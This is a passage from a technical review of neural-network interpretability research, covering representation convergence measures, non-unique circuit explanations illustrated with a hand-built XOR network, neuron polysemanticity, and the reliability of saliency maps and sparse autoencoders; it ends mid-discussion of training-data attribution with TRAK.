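Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in architecture, training task or type of data. To compare two networks, they list each image's k nearest neighbours in both representations and average, over all images, the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a varied set of new tasks were more like one another than those that did badly.

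In stitching experiments, researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found in 2015 that this worked even when one network had been trained on objects and the other on scenes, and that early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks' representations converge. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, each added task rules out some representations that worked for fewer tasks, and deep networks favour simple solutions, which leaves fewer possibilities. *Contextures* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the first argument, in which a growing network's representation approaches a set of functions that do not depend on the architecture. The second argument implies that a classifier trained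 on a single task is less likely to converge. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, became less similar to language models after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification.

Individual neurons can match too. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched a set of vision models for neurons that respond to the same parts of the same images. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) counted such neurons in models of increasing size, pairing two neurons if each was the other's closest match. The count grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by about 60 per cent. Untrained networks had almost no shared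 neurons, so the matches come from training.

Both sides can use this result, since larger networks have more in common but also more that is unique to each. But it provides little evidence about supervised classifiers, because the vision experiments paired image generators with networks trained on captions or unlabelled pictures.

### How two measures can disagree

Suppose three networks represent each image by a single number, and we give them two cats, two dogs and two trucks.

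| Images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Dogs | 10, 11 | 20, 21 | 3, 4 |
| Trucks | 20, 21 | 10, 11 | 20, 21 |

In every network, each image's nearest neighbour is the other image of its kind, so the neighbour measure gives any pair of networks the maximum score of 1. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities across the whole collection. For one-number representations, its standard linear version equals the squared correlation, which is 0.25 for A and B. Network A places dogs between cats and trucks, while B places trucks between cats and dogs. A and B would therefore be judged identical using the neighbour measure alone, but mostly different using CKA alone.

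Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that whether networks appear to converge depends on the similarity measure, and that network size inflates the scores. For unrelated representations, CKA rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of images. The neighbour score for k neighbours and n images averages k/(n − 1) regardless of the number of dimensions, or about 1 per cent with 10 neighbours and 1,024 images. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best-matching pair also scores higher by chance.

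To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images of one network many times, recorded the best score after each shuffle, and rescaled the real score so that a value typical of shuffled data became zero. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall geometry or even on the distances between neighbours.

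*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes two differences, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the images in each representation with the shortest possible network of lines, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two representations share. In the example, A and B share three of five links, whereas A and C share all five, even though the gap between cats and dogs is 9 in A and 2 in C. On real models, this measure also rose with ability after the correction. The trend weakened at both scales when distances also had to match. Models therefore seem to agree on more than small neighbourhoods, but much less on how far apart things are.

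Two networks can have a high neighbour score without any training. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports that untrained vision networks of the same architecture share 83 per cent of their neighbours on average. Shuffling cannot correct for this, because the similarity comes from giving similar networks the same images. The problem is more serious for comparisons between classifiers of one architecture than for the pairs of vision and language models.

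### Measurements on supervised classifiers

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison that includes many supervised classifiers. The researchers gave 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models, 64 of them ImageNet classifiers. They split the similarities between photographs in each model's second-to-last layer into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score, which might be high for animals or for red things. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with the best-matching dimensions in the other models, corrected for chance.

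Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, whereas repeated runs for a single model reach about 0.84. Most models had both widely shared and highly specific dimensions. Universality barely correlated with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04 across 101 models) or the number of parameters (0.08 across all 162). Architecture made no significant difference among the 64 ImageNet classifiers.

This counts against the idea that classifiers necessarily become more alike as they get better at their own task. It does not flatly contradict Huh and colleagues, who ranked models by their success on many tasks and compared which inputs each model represents as similar.

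People could interpret nearly all of the most universal dimensions, which mostly corresponded to kinds of object, but could not interpret 78 per cent of the least universal ones. The least universal dimensions contributed just as much to a model's pattern of similarities, so an account of the shared dimensions alone would leave out a large part of each representation. It is less clear whether such an account would leave out much of the decision, because the output layer may give the least universal dimensions little weight. The differences between models are at least partly systematic. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) found that a trained predictor can anticipate where the representations of several vision models will disagree.

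### Results that would move each side

To test whether networks decide alike, researchers could train many classifiers to equal accuracy, make the same edits to the same images, such as removing a source tag or swapping a marker, and compare the changes in the logits. If the changes nearly matched across seeds and architectures, that would be the strongest support for the view that networks decide alike, and one account could cover many networks. The view would also gain support if the spread in accuracy on corrupted images shrank to the level expected by chance as classifiers improved, but BiT's results on altered contrast currently suggest otherwise.

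Matching labels are limited evidence that two accurate networks decide for the same reasons, because such networks often agree by chance. Two networks that are each right on 90 per cent of images will both be right or both be wrong on about 82 per cent of them, even if their errors are independent. *LAION-C* (2025) describes a measure called error consistency, which subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by its largest possible value. If the two networks were both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of images, their error consistency would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

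The strongest evidence for the opposing view would be classifiers that share nearly all their neighbours but respond differently to the same edit, because they would show that similar representations do not determine which cues the output uses. D'Amour and colleagues compared only behaviour, and Mahner and colleagues only representations. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) comes closer to comparing both. It found that runs with different seeds develop markedly different representations early in pretraining and keep them, and it links these differences to how well the networks generalise after fine-tuning. If the same holds for equally accurate image classifiers, a general theory would have to predict which representation each seed produces before it could explain a particular network's decisions.

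## Whether a network has one correct internal description

Retraining a network with a different seed can change how it makes decisions. But several descriptions of how a network works may fit even a single trained network whose weights are all known. Identifiability is the question of whether the usual tests of circuits and algorithms rule out every description except one.

### Many circuits and many algorithms

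For very small networks, researchers can check by exhaustive search whether only one description is correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, lists every candidate explanation of small networks trained on Boolean functions. It tests the field's two main strategies, and neither gives a unique answer. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it, but several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The second is to choose an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry it out. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe this as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits.

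A network small enough to check by hand shows how this happens. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs, a and b, is 1. Its four ReLU neurons are

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), h₃ = max(0, a + b), h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1),

and its logit is h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄ − 0.5.

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
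| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

A common way to test whether a set of neurons is a circuit is to set all the other neurons to zero and check that the labels stay the same. Of the 16 possible sets, six pass. Two of these, {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, contain no unnecessary neurons, and they share no neurons. They also work differently, since {h₁, h₂} checks whether either input exceeds the other, while {h₃, h₄} adds the inputs and subtracts 2 if both are 1.

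The circuit {h₃, h₄} can itself be read in two ways. In the first, h₃ counts the ones and h₄ is the carry digit, as in binary addition. In the second, h₃ means "a or b" and h₄ means "a and b", so the circuit computes "a or b, but not both". Copying either neuron's value from one input to another cannot distinguish the two readings, because both correctly predict the label after every such swap.

A stricter test would require a circuit to reproduce the network's logits as well as its labels. The only circuit that passes is the whole network of four neurons, because each two-neuron circuit gives a logit of 0.5 where the network gives 1.5.

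### When the translation does the work

Causal abstraction uses a rule to translate the state of a network's neurons into the variables of an algorithm. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if this rule can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm, so a match gives no information about the network.

The classifier flags a scan if it is sharp and shows a shadow or a swelling. Suppose one of its layers gives each of the eight possible scans a different representation, and someone claims that this layer stores the variable "sharp and shadow". The translation can be a lookup table that turns each representation into the variable's value and a tag identifying the scan. Replacing that value with the one from another scan may produce a pair that belongs to none of the eight. The table's designer can map this new pair back to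 any state of the layer, and so can choose one that leads to the label the algorithm predicts. Every swap then succeeds because of how the table was built, and a table built for "shadow or swelling" would succeed equally well.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They compared untrained language models, with random weights, to an algorithm that works out which person a sentence should mention next. The models could not do this task, but with a flexible enough translation, every swap gave the result that the algorithm predicted.

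The usual safeguard is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations of a layer's coordinates. This prevents some absurd results. For example, if lookup tables were allowed, XOR would count as already computed in the raw inputs a and b. Linear translations rule this out because no weighted sum of a and b separates the inputs whose XOR is 1 from the others.

Linearity is harder to justify as a fact about networks. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested the assumption that features are linear directions and that a longer vector means a stronger feature. Hewitt trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to a hidden layer to change a model's behaviour, that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one.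 If directions were features, changing a vector's strength should change only the intensity of its effect, and adding two vectors should combine their effects. The results show that networks can process directions in very nonlinear ways, but because Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, they do not show that the features a network learns by itself usually do so.

Other safeguards are to limit the complexity of the translation or to fit it on some inputs and test it on others. A lookup table for eight scans would fail on a ninth, but a very flexible translation might learn the task well enough to pass on new inputs too. Sutter and colleagues also see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match.

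### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Sun and Toneva ask only whether two networks share an algorithm, so they don't have to choose one. In their framework, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't list all these networks, so they generate a sample. They start with a network whose circuit for the task is known and alter the components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged.

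Sun and Toneva then compare hidden representations by how well a linear map turns one network's into the other's. In each of n rounds they make one variant of each network and check whether each network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. If s of these 2n comparisons favour the variant, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should win about half the time. In ten rounds, 11 wins out of 20 give a congruity of 0.9, while 20 out of 20 give 0.

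They first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They built each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

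The next experiment compared pretrained language models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If such results hold up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the account to a larger one.

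The method still depends on the choices that make circuits ambiguous. For the XOR network, someone who starts from {h₁, h₂} would create variants by altering h₃ and h₄, while someone who starts from {h₃, h₄} would alter h₁ and h₂. The two samples would have different representations, so the score could depend on which circuit a researcher found. The comparison is also linear, so Hewitt's doubts apply to it. Sun and Toneva tie each interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction because they found that equivalence without one leads to pathological results.

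### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

Researchers also disagree about which parts a description should name. The first large attempt to reverse-engineer a network studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, as a major obstacle to that work. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

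The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Two numbers can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. When two are present at that strength, the reading for each is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well if features seldom occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly with the number of neurons.

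On this view, a single neuron has no meaning of its own, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used this method to split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original project and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the superposition account of InceptionV1 in October 2026. Newsroom America (2026), a news site, reports that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. "Cat or car" and "V shape" describe many of the same photographs, so the two descriptions cannot be distinguished by looking only at the images that activate the neuron most. They could be distinguished by testing the neuron on drawings of a V with no cat or car, or on photographs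 of cats with the V edited out. If the neuron detects the shared V, it cannot by itself explain why the network answers "cat" rather than "car", so later layers would have to combine its output with something else.

Cammarata's wider argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is based on retrained networks. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. This result is the essay's most direct evidence against superposition, which predicts more mixing when a network has fewer neurons. The evidence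 comes from one type of image classifier, and someone still has to judge which neurons are easy to interpret.

Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these had one main function, another 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. Both the models and the tools had changed since then, so the difference does not measure how much the networks improved. Cammarata warns that the percentages also depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as "one thing".

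### Tests by ablation and by output

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues provided more systematic evidence in November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given this description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

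*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. It describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

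This figure is consistent with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron would count as polysemantic by its inputs but simple by its output. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. A readable neuron therefore explains only part of how a model recalls a fact.

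Critics doubt that understanding individual neurons is enough to understand a whole network. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

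inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity claim on 23 models, asking how many neurons each must keep per token (a word or part of a word) to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if a person can read every neuron, an explanation of one prediction may then become longer as models grow.

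### Why some coordinates may be better than others

Mathematics gives a partial reason to prefer neurons as the coordinates for describing a layer. If two layers had no activation function between them, we could rotate the representation h to Rh and replace the next weight matrix W with WR⁻¹ without changing the result, since WR⁻¹Rh = Wh. No set of coordinates would then be special. ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if we rotate (1, −1) by 90 degrees to (1, 1), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1).

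The layers of a transformer add their outputs to a shared running total, called the residual stream, where no activation function singles out particular coordinates. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons of the fully connected layers, where overlapping features would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons could be good units for describing what a layer computes but not the information passed between layers.

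The special status of neurons doesn't make every other description wrong. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders, so brevity alone is no reason to prefer either. How useful neurons are, compared with the alternatives, depends on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), individual neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

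### When several descriptions do harm

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and lets people change its behaviour reliably. By this standard, the two readings of {h₃, h₄} can coexist. The counting account gives the exact contribution to the logit, while the coarser "or, except when both" account gives only the label, which is enough for someone who wants only that. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change of emphasis at Anthropic, from breaking models down completely into components to describing them at different levels of abstraction.

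The choice between {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} matters more, because the network uses both. Someone who had found only {h₁, h₂} would expect removing h₁ to change the answer for (1, 0) from 1 to 0. In the full network the answer stays at 1, because h₃ still contributes enough to the logit. An account that passes every test of whether a circuit is sufficient can therefore wrongly predict the effect of a repair.

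An incomplete account could be worse for the patient than none. A network might have one circuit that detects a shadow and another that detects a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. If the tag appears on every test scan with a shadow and on no others, either circuit alone could reproduce all the labels. A researcher who stopped at the shadow circuit would tell the patient that the network had found a sign of disease, although it might have flagged a healthy scan with the same tag. To find the mistake, the researcher would have to remove the tag from some images, add it to others, and check which account still predicted the network's answers.

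## Whether practical transparency tools report what the theories define

Editing images to find out what a network relies on takes time and requires a hypothesis to test. Most people who want to know why a network gave an answer instead use a ready-made tool that returns a picture or a list of scores. Each tool estimates a well-defined mathematical quantity, but treating that quantity as the reason for a decision requires a further assumption.

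| Tool | What it estimates | Assumption needed to read it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | Derivative of an output with respect to each pixel | The effect of tiny changes shows what the decision rests on |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Each pixel's share of the output score under a fixed rule for passing the score back | The rule divides credit in the way the network combines evidence |
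| Local surrogate model | Slopes of a simple model fitted to the network's outputs near the input | The simple model fits well, and the altered inputs it was fitted to are realistic |
| Concept vector | Derivative of a logit along a direction that separates examples of a concept from other inputs | The direction stands for that concept and nothing else |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few directions that add up to roughly the hidden representation | The network computes with the same directions |

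### How the tools work

The choice of which output to differentiate affects a saliency map, even for the hand-built network for the two Gaussian clouds, whose logit is 2x₁. Real classifiers usually have one logit per class, so suppose the network computes z₁ = 2x₁ + 3x₂ for class 1 and z₀ = 3x₂ for class 0. The difference z₁ − z₀ is still 2x₁, so every probability and label stays the same.

| Output | Saliency at (0.5, 3): horizontal, height | Saliency at (2, 3): horizontal, height |
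|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 | 0.39, 0 | 0.04, 0 |
| z₁ − z₀ | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| z₁ alone | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

The probability is almost flat at (2, 3), so someone comparing the two points by probability would conclude that horizontal position matters least where the network's confidence is highest. The map for z₁ alone gives its highest score to height, which cannot affect the label. The difference between the logits is the right output to use when explaining why the network assigns class 1 rather than class 0.

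Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015. It starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. A neuron j with relevance Rⱼ divides it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] Rⱼ,

where aᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ the weight from i to j. For the hand-built network at (0.5, 3), the whole logit of 1 goes back to the horizontal coordinate. In a ReLU network without biases, this basic rule gives each input its value multiplied by its gradient, here 0.5 × 2. Practitioners often use variants that favour positive contributions. These give cleaner pictures, but they also divide the credit differently.

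The best-known local surrogate is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a linear model g by minimising

Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the network's output for the copy z and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. For photographs, the copies have whole patches blanked out. The slopes depend on how wide the neighbourhood is. At x₁ = 0.5 in the two-cloud example, a very narrow neighbourhood gives the probability a slope of 0.39. A Gaussian neighbourhood with a standard deviation of 2 gives 0.18.

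Concept vectors let people examine a network using concepts they choose. In the method of Been Kim and colleagues (2018), a user who wants to know whether stripes matter for "zebra" collects striped images and random ones. A linear classifier learns to separate their hidden representations, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to its boundary. The score is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step along that vector raises the "zebra" logit. If most of the striped images also show grass, the vector will mix stripes with grass.

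A sparse autoencoder approximates a representation h by

ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ,

where the dⱼ are learned directions and most of the strengths zⱼ are zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|zⱼ|, or a similar loss. Nothing in this loss refers to what later layers do with h, so an accurate reconstruction does not show that the network uses these directions.

### An input that is unrelated to the class

The word "important" is ambiguous when noise is correlated, because an input can improve a classifier without predicting the class on its own. Suppose the two coordinates of each Gaussian cloud have a correlation of 0.5, while the means stay at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Height alone still doesn't predict the class, because both classes have the same distribution of heights. But height is correlated with the noise in the horizontal coordinate, so the ideal classifier uses it to subtract part of that noise.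 Its logit is 2.67x₁ − 1.33x₂, and its error rate is 12.4 per cent instead of 15.9. A saliency map gives height half the score of horizontal position.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed this family of problems and found that most popular methods assign importance to such an input. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label. By that standard the scores are misleading, since a doctor might mistake the highlighted feature for a sign of disease. Defenders of these methods can answer that the network does use height, so a tool that left it out would misdescribe the network.

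Both standards are reasonable, but they test for different things, and a map does not show which role a highlighted feature plays. Wilming and colleagues discuss an alternative that reports the covariance between each input and the output. It gives height a score of exactly zero, but it does not show that moving a point vertically changes the logit.

### Sanity checks

Some saliency maps hardly depend on the network's trained weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. One of the classifiers was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, gave practically the same maps however many layers were random. Its maps resembled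 the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. The maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, did change.

With integrated gradients, the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately as the layers' trained weights were replaced with random ones. But the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so a viewer judging by eye would have missed the change.

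In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95 per cent training accuracy. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an MNIST image, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

Several researchers who developed relevance propagation replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They proved that a map of pure noise gets nearly the best possible score on a common version of the test, because noise never resembles the original map. They also found that randomising one layer of a 34-layer ResNet left its logits clearly correlated with the original ones, since the residual connections carry information past that layer, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same. When they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, guided backpropagation and several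 forms of relevance propagation predicted the drop in the network's confidence much better than plain gradients did.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

These replies undermine the use of the test to rank methods, but they do not justify trusting a map that stays the same when the whole network is random. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a separate weakness of blurring in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. If either of two signs is enough for a label, removing one does not change the prediction, so the blurring test wrongly counts it as irrelevant.

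### Tests with planted answers

To make sure they knew what the network used, Zhou and colleagues took photographs of easily confused bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered only the images labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the colours. An accurate network then has to rely on the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy.

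For these accurate networks, a correct map should put nearly all its weight on the altered region. None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, did best, putting 69 per cent of its weight on regions that covered 40 per cent of the image on average. A random map would put 40 per cent of its weight there. The maps were better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, although a network can use either.

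The same paper tested attention weights, which some people use to identify the words a language network relies on. In reviews where only the choice between "the" and "a" revealed the label, these words received 8.6 per cent of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the text. Networks that first select a few words and then classify from those alone did much better on this task.

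The choice of planted answer can determine the result. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) scored tools by how closely they matched the change in the model's output when an input was altered, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Tool | Table with three inputs | Bird silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 |
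| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| SHAP (sampled) | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 |

The test on the tabular data almost guaranteed that the gradient would do well. The researchers lowered each input by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output, which is a standard way to approximate a derivative. Integrated gradients and SHAP scored lower because they measure the effect of much larger changes. On the silhouettes, the researchers made a large change, removing a wing or a beak, and no tool's scores came close to matching the effect.

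In October 2026 *WOMBAT* reported similar results for classifiers of molecules whose correct explanations are known. Gradient-based methods and SHAP clearly beat two tools designed for such classifiers, but perfect scores were rare. In one case, where the classifier was detecting a nitrogen group, integrated gradients gave a carbon atom outside the group a higher score than the group itself.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

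As a sanity check on sparse autoencoders, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions identified the words that activated it. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The scores fell to near chance when the input was fresh noise for every word.

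A random network can produce describable features because most words appear rarely in text, and random layers may preserve this sparsity. But Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, whereas those in trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, a difference the usual scores do not measure.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial representations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four leading sparse autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

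They then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 while holding each direction close to a random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.79 for reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for ordinary ones, and 0.88 for how well descriptions fitted the features, compared with 0.90. The constrained autoencoders also did about as well as ordinary ones at targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

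This baseline is not fully random, because each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees. With completely fixed directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary training. Learning the directions therefore helps. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

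Researchers are developing better designs and better tests. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 planted features. No design was perfect, but the Matryoshka autoencoder matched the planted features most closely, even though its reconstructions were poor. It trains nested groups of directions so that each group reconstructs the representation on its own.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures in the standard test suite and found that scores on two of them could get worse as an autoencoder trained. The most reliable measure used 113 data sets, whereas the usual version uses five.

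Combining tools does not solve this problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used attribution scores to look for the autoencoder features affected by a known edit. SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions and 0.52 for removals, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Whether explanations help people

An imperfect tool might still be useful. The wolf classifier that relied on snow was built that way deliberately for the paper that introduced LIME. In that study, 27 graduate students saw ten of its predictions. Before seeing explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations clearly helped, though snow is easy to recognise once a map highlights it.

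Later studies were less encouraging. In 2020 Julius Adebayo and colleagues asked people to judge whether image classifiers were fit for sale. They relied mainly on whether the labels were right, and the maps did little to help them identify defective classifiers. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people simple models that predicted apartment prices. Participants who could see how a model with few inputs worked were better at predicting its output, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes.

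*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Some kinds of explanation improve people's predictions of what a model will do, while others make no difference or are associated with worse predictions. Several studies also found that explanations make people rely on a system whether or not it is right, so a convincing but unfaithful explanation could do more harm than no explanation.

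Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before inspecting a real network, developers train one that is certain to use a known artefact and check that their tool reveals it. This would catch a tool that misses hospital tags, but only if developers thought to test for them.

### Where theory has reached practice

Three kinds of tool report a quantity that a theory defines. One traces a prediction to training examples. The neural tangent kernel at the starting weights does this reliably only in the lazy regime, so newer methods compute the kernel at the final weights. TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues published in 2023, treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are compressed gradients. The effect of training example i on the output for x is then roughly

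g(x)ᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹gᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where g(x) and gᵢ are the gradients for the new input and the example, G has all the training gradients as rows, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the example's correct label. Examples that the network already fits with confidence count for little.

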